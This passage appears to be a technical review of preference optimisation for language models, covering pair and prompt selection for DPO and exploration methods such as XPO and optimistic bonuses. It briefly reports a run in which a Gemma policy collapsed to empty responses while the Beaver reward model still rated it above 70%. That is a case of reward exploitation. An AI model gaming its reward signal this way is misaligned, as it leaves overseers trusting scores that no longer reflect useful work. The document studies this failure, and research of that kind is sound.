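Selection seemed to protect the smallest Gemma model from collapse. The table shows how much its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks changed when Oh and colleagues trained it for harmlessness. The ranges are standard deviations across the three seeds.

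| Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a safety reward model | −9.55 ± 15.90 points | +0.06 ± 0.36 points |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | −12.35 ± 14.08 points | −0.39 ± 0.84 points |

Such a collapse may not show up in win rates at all. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet Beaver's win rate for the policy was above 70%.

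The protection may be partly luck. A mean of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. Six of the 27 combinations show a similar pattern with random pairs, and three do with selected pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts with the Skywork reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points with both random and selected pairs. If each case is one bad run in three, about 6 of 81 runs went badly with random pairs and about 3 of 81 with selected pairs, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

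### Whether the selection rule explains the disagreement

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y) over the sampled responses. It then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the reward that the policy implies, β log(π/π_ref). Neither step measures uncertainty about the reward.

Both steps have problems. The entropy estimate is a sum over every token, uncorrected for length, so it favours prompts with long answers. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the implied gap is zero for every pair and can't be used to rank them.

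Later in training, the pairs with large implied gaps are those on which the policy already strongly favors one response. When a label agrees with an implied gap of 3, the factor 1 − σ(m) in the DPO update is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the policy changes very little. Weaker updates would explain both the lower win rates and the lower risk of collapse. Oh and colleagues didn't measure update size, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

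A better measure of uncertainty might not have helped, though. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared many rules for choosing pairs, using the same prompts and the same pool of responses from 30 open-weight models. A large language model was the judge. For each rule, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO on the resulting pairs, and separately trained a reward model on them. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points.

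| How the pairs were chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain predicted choice | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, with no judging | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs did worse than choosing pairs at random, so replacing Oh and colleagues' rule with reward uncertainty probably would not have reversed their result. Double Thompson sampling also did worse than random choice here, because it tends to compare two strong responses.

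The two large-gap rules did best among those that use one comparison per prompt. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they beat random selection with 60,000. So the number of labels can't explain why Oh and colleagues saw no benefit, and neither can model size, which was similar.

The way the labels are used is a more likely explanation. In DPO, the policy learns directly from each labelled pair, so it helps to have a good response to imitate and a clearly worse one to avoid. In DeepMind's method, the labels train a reward model, which then picks other pairs for training the policy. The evaluator has judged only a quarter of the pairs in each policy update. An uncertain pair can therefore improve the reward model even if it isn't a good example for the policy.

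The last row of the table shows why benchmark scores are a poor way to judge selection. Pairing a large Qwen model with a small one and assuming that the large one wins gave the best DPO result of all. This method used no labels, so it can't have taught the policy anything about this judge's preferences. The reward model trained on the same pairs was by far the worst.

It's also unclear whether the large-gap rules help reward models. Melikidze and colleagues tested both rules again with five random seeds, and the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost the same as random pairs gave in the main experiment. The advantage for DPO shrank but remained large, at 11.4 and 10.1 points. Given enough data, random pairs did much better with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, than with DPO.

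How much selection helps also depends on how varied the pool of responses is. When 30 different models have answered a prompt, two random responses will usually differ in some useful way, so selection adds little. When one policy wrote nearly all the responses, many random pairs are near-copies, so selection should help more, as long as a few samples still differ. Oh and colleagues think the policy's own responses were varied enough in their experiments for random pairs to work well. None of these studies measured the benefit of selection round by round as a policy's responses became more alike.

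### Near-ties that are still uncertain

Besides the ratio described earlier, Zhao and Jun offer a simpler score that favours near-ties without favouring near-copies:

confidence width − |predicted gap|

The score is positive only if the winner is still uncertain given the data. With a width of two standard errors, the funny and thorough pair from the earlier example scores 0.59, the near-copies score 0.06, and the other two pairs score below zero.

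Zhao and Jun prove how many labels this can save when the aim is to predict every winner. Suppose each of k features has its own pair, and every weight is 1 except one small weight ε. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly takes labels in proportion to k/ε², because it keeps labelling the easy pairs while it resolves the hard one. Choosing pairs by their score takes labels in proportion to k + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, those expressions are 10,000 and 200.

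On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the score predicted held-out choices more accurately, averaged over 50 runs, than those trained on pairs chosen by five other rules. The determinant rule did well early on but then stopped improving, while the plain near-tie rule started slowly and caught up. When Zhao and Jun used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, the score still did best, but its lead over the determinant rule was small, and some confidence intervals for its advantage over other rules included zero.

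In a synthetic test of 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that all differed in the same hidden direction. The plain near-tie rule used most of its labels on these pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. It produced confident estimates for far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice.

### Selecting prompts instead of pairs

If all the responses to a prompt are nearly the same, no choice of pair will help, and the operator can do better with another prompt. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks prompts by *preference variance*. This is calculated by sampling five responses, using a reward model to predict the probability that each response beats each of the others, and taking the variance of those probabilities. The variance is 0 if the model predicts a tie for every pair, and it is at most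 0.25.

Preference variance and ensemble disagreement are both variances of a predicted choice, but preference variance is taken across many pairs under one reward model, and ensemble disagreement is taken across many reward models on one pair. A prompt can therefore have high preference variance even when the reward model is already certain and correct about every winner.

Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. In the earlier three-response example, the preference variance is 0.0127 under the reference policy and 0.0001 under the narrowed policy. Other things being equal, narrowing lowers the gradient's upper limit to about a fifth of its original value.

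In their experiments, Guo and colleagues trained on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, on a random half, and on the lowest half. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
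| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The order is the same every time, but the advantage over a random half ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points. Each training pair consisted of the sampled responses with the highest and lowest reward model scores, so high variance also meant a clearer contrast.

In Guo and colleagues' main result, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts produced a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. They did not compare this with training on a random 10%. The full-data model stopped improving about two-thirds of the way through training, so much of the dataset may have been redundant, and a random 10% might have come close. They also describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge.

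Selecting prompts by preference variance can leave some scoring errors uncorrected, which matters in a long training loop. If the reward model wrongly gives all the responses to a prompt the same score, the prompt ranks last and evaluators never see it. Sending evaluators some prompts chosen at random, regardless of rank, avoids this. These prompts also give the operator a fair sample for tracking near-ties and agreement between evaluators, since pairs selected by preference variance would distort both.

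### Responses that nobody sampled

Every rule here chooses from responses that already exist. The three-response example shows how far that can go when the policy has narrowed to β = 0.1. Suppose the operator samples 16 responses to each prompt, labels one pair, and always picks the wanted comparison if it is available:

| Average number of labels for 100 contests | Random pair | Best possible selection from 16 |
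|---|---|---|
| A against B | 14,900 | 1,910 |
| A against C | 6.7 million | 830,000 |
| B against C | 2 billion | 17 million |

For the two comparisons that involve A, selection cuts the number of labels about eightfold. This is the largest reduction it can achieve for any rare response paired with a common one, because 16 samples are eight times as likely as 2 to include the rare response. Selection doesn't reduce the number of responses that must be generated. Getting 100 contests between A and C takes about 13 million responses with or without it.

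An operator could skip prompts on which all 16 responses are alike and pay for only 100 labels, but would still have to generate the 13 million responses, whatever the scoring rule. Sampling can also exclude some responses entirely. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from the policy's five most likely options, so a response that began with the sixth most likely token could never appear in their pool, however uncertain the 100 heads' predictions about it would have been.

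The same limit appears in Zhao and Jun's lower bound on the number of labels, which is infinite if any pair's winner depends on a direction that the labelled pairs leave undetermined. The operator then has to bring in responses from another source or change how the policy explores, for instance by adding a bonus for uncertain responses.

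## Training the model to try responses it would rarely produce

In the three-response example, evaluators will hardly ever see C from the narrowed policy unless the operator makes the policy *explore*, that is, give responses it would otherwise rarely give. The simplest way to do this is to sample more randomly.

### Higher temperature and wider token sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Sampling at temperature t raises every token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1 (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Raising k or p keeps more tokens.

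Raising the temperature is less effective than it would be if it acted on whole responses, because it acts on individual tokens. Applied to whole responses, t = 2 would raise C's probability from 1 in 133,000 to 1 in 386. But most tokens affect only wording. A policy that writes "begins" 60% of the time and "starts" 40% of the time varies between them at any ordinary temperature. A choice of substance, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief, may depend on a few tokens where a narrowed policy almost always makes the same choice. If the policy chooses the thief 0.34% of the time, a temperature of 1.25 raises that to only about 1%.

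Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely at every token. Suppose that at each step, when t = 1, a thousand equally likely unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and one suitable token has the rest. The chance that a 300-token response contains at least one unsuitable token is 3% at t = 1, 53% at t = 1.25 and 99.8% at t = 1.5.

Measurements mostly fit this account. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), variety of vocabulary came close to human levels at a temperature of 1, but temperatures of 1.1 to 1.3 produced nonsense. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which asked models for numerical ratings, higher temperatures changed the format and length of the answers more than the ratings. *The Price of Format* (2025), however, reports that higher temperatures reliably increased variety of meaning, although the standard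 chat format limited the gain. The increase may not continue at the highest temperatures, since in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), variety of meaning within a run generally peaked at intermediate ones.

The clearest test uses problems whose correct answers are all known. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models logic puzzles with two, four or six solutions and measured how evenly each model's valid answers were spread across those solutions, with 100% meaning perfectly even. Raising the temperature by 0.25 added only 2 to 7 percentage points in the three models they tested at higher temperatures, and a larger increase left two of the three with almost no valid answers. Shuffling the facts and relabelling the values in each prompt added 28 to 43 points across all six models. The models behaved as if they searched for a solution in a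 fixed order and reported the first one they found. Shuffling changes which solution comes first, but raising the temperature mostly doesn't change the order.

Changing the cut-off for unlikely tokens has not clearly helped either. *Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p sampling, which sets the cut-off according to the model's confidence, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a cosine similarity above 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8, because both responses answer the same prompt. They also found no diversity benefit from min-p in human ratings that min-p's developers had collected.

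Randomness may help more when applied to the plan for a response. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes a method that samples a short statement of intent before the response. Sampling the intent at a higher temperature produced more coherent comments at the same level of diversity.

### Optimism

Unlike random sampling, *optimism* takes into account which responses the labels have left uncertain. It treats a response with an uncertain reward as if the reward were near the top of its plausible range, so the policy gives that response often and evaluators judge it. If the response is good, the policy keeps giving it. Otherwise, the labels lower its estimated reward and the policy gives it less often.

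Suppose C's estimated reward is 0 with a standard error of 1 relative to A, whose reward is 1. Adding two standard errors gives C an optimistic reward of 2, and at β = 0.1 the policy would then produce C 99.97% of the time. If C's true reward is 0, about 16 comparisons with A are enough to bring its optimistic reward below 1. Ordinary sampling from the narrowed policy would take about a million pairs to yield that many comparisons.

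However, if both responses come from the optimistic policy, nearly every pair is two copies of C, and only about 1 in 1,800 contains both C and A. One response in each pair therefore needs to come from a suitable source other than the optimistic policy.

### How XPO works

*Exploratory preference optimization* (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues proposed after proving that passive exploration can be exponentially slow, takes the other response from the reference policy:

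1. Draw a prompt, and sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the evaluator which is better, and add the result to the dataset.
3. Choose the next policy by minimising the usual DPO loss plus α × Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over all the reference policy's responses ỹ collected so far.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep whichever round's policy does best on validation data.

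The added term is smaller when the new policy gives the reference policy's responses less probability, so minimizing it moves probability towards other responses. The term can also be interpreted as optimism about how good responses can be. In DPO, a policy implies the reward β log(π/π_ref), so a policy that makes typical reference responses much less likely implies that much better responses exist. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the term selects an optimistic one, and a larger α gives optimism more weight relative to the labels.

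In the two-response problem where online DPO can get stuck, the first pair almost certainly contains the worse response twice, so only the added term affects the update. That term makes the worse response as rare as the set of candidate policies allows. In the next round, the current policy produces the better response and the reference policy produces the worse one, so the two can be compared.

With more responses, the term doesn't indicate which of the untried ones is good, so the number of labels XPO needs depends on how many distinct possibilities there are. Xie and colleagues measure this with *coverability*, C_cov. For any fixed sampling distribution, take the largest factor by which some candidate policy makes some response more likely than that distribution does. C_cov is the smallest value of this factor that any distribution can achieve. With high probability, the best policy found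 in T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C_cov × log(N T/δ) × log²T / T)

Here R is the range of the rewards, V limits the rewards that candidate policies can imply, N is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The set of candidates must include the optimal policy.

In the two-response problem, sampling each response half the time gives a C_cov of at most 2, even though at β = 0.02 the reference policy gives the better response only once in 518 samples. XPO's guarantee therefore doesn't require the starting model to cover the good responses. But if a million candidate policies each always gave a different response, C_cov would be a million and the number of labels would grow in proportion. Exploration keeps the number of labels manageable only when candidate policies overlap enough for one sampling distribution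 to cover them all.

The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 for a reward range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5, and the number of labels grows with the square of this factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) replaces this exponential dependence on the reward range with a polynomial one. Its method applies the bonus to the predicted chance of winning instead of the reward, and periodically updates the source of the second response.

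Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds, with a preference model as the evaluator and two responses per prompt. The baseline was the same procedure without the added term.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: DPO | XPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

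XPO finished about 2 points ahead on both chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these scores by 3 to 4 points. A model from Dong and colleagues' workflow, trained on the best and worst of eight samples, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, but its training used four times as many generated responses. So the experiment doesn't establish that optimism beats sampling more. It also measured response quality, which is only indirect evidence that the policy found new kinds of responses.

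### Bonuses that cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the theory behind earlier bonuses is faulty. In its general form, the bonus favours reward models under which the best policy would score highly after subtracting the KL penalty. They prove that with the usual penalty, the bonus does not change the resulting policies. For example, adding 5 to every score for a prompt raises the bonus by 5 but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy. With several other penalties, the bonus works against exploration by favouring responses that the reference policy already makes likely.

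The criticism applies less to XPO as people actually run it. XPO's added term uses the reference policy's responses as a fixed point of comparison, so shifting every score can't satisfy it. Li and colleagues' framework includes that term as a valid special case. To fix the problem, they propose a family of bonuses that shrink as the current policy gives more probability to the reference policy's responses. In practice, they apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely.

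They tested three of these bonuses under the usual KL penalty:

| Test | DPO | XPO | Three repaired bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, win rate over starting model | 78.42% | 79.71% | 79.71–81.00% |
| Llama 3 8B, win rate over starting model | 73.11% | 72.40% | 74.34–74.98% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 25.72% | not reported | 24.90–28.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths problems solved within 16 attempts | 56.94% | not reported | 61.87–62.75% |

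The first three rows show differences no larger than the seed variation that Xie and colleagues describe. The maths result is stronger. For that test, Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model had failed twice in a row, where exploration should matter most. (Some of these can't have been very hard, since a model with a 30% success rate fails twice in a row about half the time.)

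The sampled responses became less typical of the reference policy, but their wording hardly became more varied. With DPO, 84.18% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.20–84.48% with the new bonuses. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss, fell when the bonus was larger, and returned to the baseline when it was smaller.

Li and colleagues use rarity under the reference policy as a proxy for uncertainty. But a response may be rare because it is incoherent, and more labels aren't needed to tell that such a response is bad.

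### Choosing what to compare the new response with

Even with a sound bonus, the operator may learn little if the two responses in each pair come from the wrong policies. Li and Yan (2025) prove this with two small examples in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

VPO, a method related to XPO that draws both responses from the current policy, can get stuck on poor responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. VPO measures its optimism against a fixed policy, which in this example gives the best response more than half the time. If the first pair doesn't include the best response, VPO favors the other two because it has no data on how they compare with the best one. The policy then gives almost only those two, and comparing them with each other never corrects the mistake.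 With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that VPO stays at least 0.5 short of the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. Ordinary sampling from the reference policy would include the best response in more than half of all pairs.

The other example concerns XPO and a similar method, SELM. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and the reference policy gives the worst one 99.98% of the time. The current policy soon learns to avoid it. But the reference policy keeps supplying it as the opponent, and it loses almost every time, so the labels don't show whether 8 or 10 is better. Evaluators comparing those two directly would pick the better one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for 10,000 rounds, with a probability of at least 1 in 64. A policy that splits evenly between the two good responses gives up about 1 point of reward on average.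 (This doesn't contradict XPO's guarantee, whose factor e^(2R) is about 485 million when R = 10.)

Li and Yan's fix compares the current policy with the previous round's policy, and measures optimism relative to the latest policy. Both policies improve over time, so the labels stay informative about the gaps that matter. The bound on total regret grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or T^0.52 at β = 0.1, with no exponential factors. But it also grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model, and the paper contains no experiments. Wu and colleagues' paper on f-divergences also pairs the current policy with the previous one. If outputs are converging, the two policies may give nearly identical responses unless the bonus has moved the current policy to something new.

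Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on the comparisons already collected:

bonus = γ × √(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

Here d is the feature difference, V is the sum of d dᵀ over past pairs plus a small constant on the diagonal, and γ sets the size of the bonus. This is the standard error in the determinant rule without the p(1 − p) weights, so it targets directions that earlier labels left undetermined.

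Their practical loss applies the bonus only to responses in stored comparisons, so it can bring back a response the policy has stopped producing but can't find a new one. If the policy now implies a reward of −4 for a response, a bonus of 2 makes the upward push on its probability about six times as strong. At an implied reward of 0, the same bonus more than halves the push, because the logistic function flattens out. The guarantee also assumes that the sampled pairs keep varying in every feature direction, which stops being true as the policy narrows. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other methods on benchmarks.

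### Rewarding variety directly

Another option is to add a term for variety to the training objective. The simplest is η times the policy's entropy. This entropy bonus has the same optimum as a response-level temperature of (β + η)/β. In the three-response example with β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, that temperature is 2, and the best policy gives C once in 386 samples. Unlike ordinary temperature, the bonus can train the policy to vary whole responses, but it gives the same reward to twenty paraphrases of A as to twenty different ideas.

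Rewarding differences in meaning requires a way to measure them, but changes in style can easily raise the usual measures. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The instruction raised a measure of how many dimensions the responses' representations used from 13.8 to 44.8. When a language model labelled the ideas in the responses, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 without the instruction and 3.99 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A training objective based on the first measure would have mostly rewarded new phrasing.

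Judging variety by the ideas themselves is safer. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled metaphors compare time to a river and score 1, while one compares it to a glacier and scores 0.5. If responses with the same idea split their reward, each river metaphor gets 0.07 and the glacier metaphor keeps 0.5, so training makes the glacier metaphor more common. A nonsensical idea still gets little reward because its quality score is low. However, the rule can only reward ideas that the model produces. C would appear in about one of every 8,300 groups of 16 responses, so an operator should introduce such a reward before the policy narrows.

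A novelty bonus can also be based on counts of how often the model has produced each response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, which favours rare responses. Another possibility, which Hou and Tang point to, is training a model to give several answers at once.

### Asking evaluators about constructed responses

An operator who already knows which response is missing doesn't have to wait for the policy to find it:

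1. Add an instruction to the prompt that calls for the missing type of response, such as comparing time to a thief.
2. Generate the response, then remove the instruction.
3. Show it to evaluators beside an ordinary response to the original prompt.

A model trained to try responses it would rarely produce may need only one extra generation per comparison, far fewer than sampling from the narrowed policy would take. Hou and Tang's puzzles suggest that models can often produce such responses when asked. In puzzles with six solutions, their three main models gave the rarest solution in 4–10% of answers when any solution was allowed. When added facts ruled out the other solutions, the models gave it 95–100% of the time. However, the added facts also made the puzzles easier, and an open-ended request has no list of valid answers to check against.

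Constructed pairs can also separate qualities that always occur together, like length and detail in the earlier example. A person or model can rewrite an answer at twice the length without adding detail, and evaluators can compare the two versions.

Hou and Tang checked answers against known solutions, so their results don't show how consistently people judge constructed responses. The instruction may also leave traces in the responses, such as an unusually emphatic thief, that the reward model learns to recognise. Generating some of the ordinary responses with a harmless extra instruction would help prevent this. A more basic limit is that the operator has to think of the missing type, so optimism is more useful for types nobody has thought to list.

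### What exploration costs and when it pays

Exploratory responses are often worse than ordinary ones. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a large open model averaged 39.3 on a maths competition at a temperature of 1 and scored 37 at 1.2 with min-p sampling. Chance could explain part of the drop, since scores at lower temperatures were 38 and 40. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, a temperature of 1.5 made over 70% of open models' answers unusable because of their format. Sending such answers to evaluators wastes the evaluators' time, since the ordinary response will almost always win. An automatic coherence check can remove the worst answers first.

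If real users see the exploratory responses, the operator can estimate whether exploring is worth the lost reward. Suppose C's reward might be as low as −1, against 1 for A, and the operator shows C 100 times to measure it. The loss is at most 200 points of reward. If C's true reward is 1.5, adopting it gains 0.32 per response at β = 0.1. With a 10% chance of this, the expected gain is 0.032 per response, which makes up for the loss after at most 6,250 later responses. If C could at best equal A, the gain would be 0.015 per response, and at the same 10% chance, making up for the loss would take up to about 133,000 responses. When only paid evaluators see the responses, the main cost is 100 labels.

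Optimism can also magnify the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar text. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a version that averages exp(r/β) over the plausible rewards. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, this adds variance/(2β) to the estimate. At β = 0.1, a standard error of 1 adds 5 points, far more than the difference between any two responses in the example. Training this way will push the policy to produce the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, including gibberish, until labels correct the reward model.

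For this reason, it makes sense to keep the exploring policy separate from the one users get. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, build this separation into a method for preferences that may form cycles. An explorer policy looks for comparisons that the data cover poorly, while a term in the main policy's loss favours that policy's recent responses and keeps its updates stable. They report consistent gains over other methods with Llama 3 8B. An operator using a simpler exploration bonus can get some of the same protection by training the released policy on all the labels without the bonus.

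Exploration is most likely to be worthwhile when β is small, the reference policy rarely gives a response that could plausibly be much better, and evaluators can judge that response soon after it appears. The case for exploration is also stronger if no other model or person can supply the response more easily. If the policy still gives the response a few times per thousand samples, drawing more samples and selecting pairs will usually be enough.
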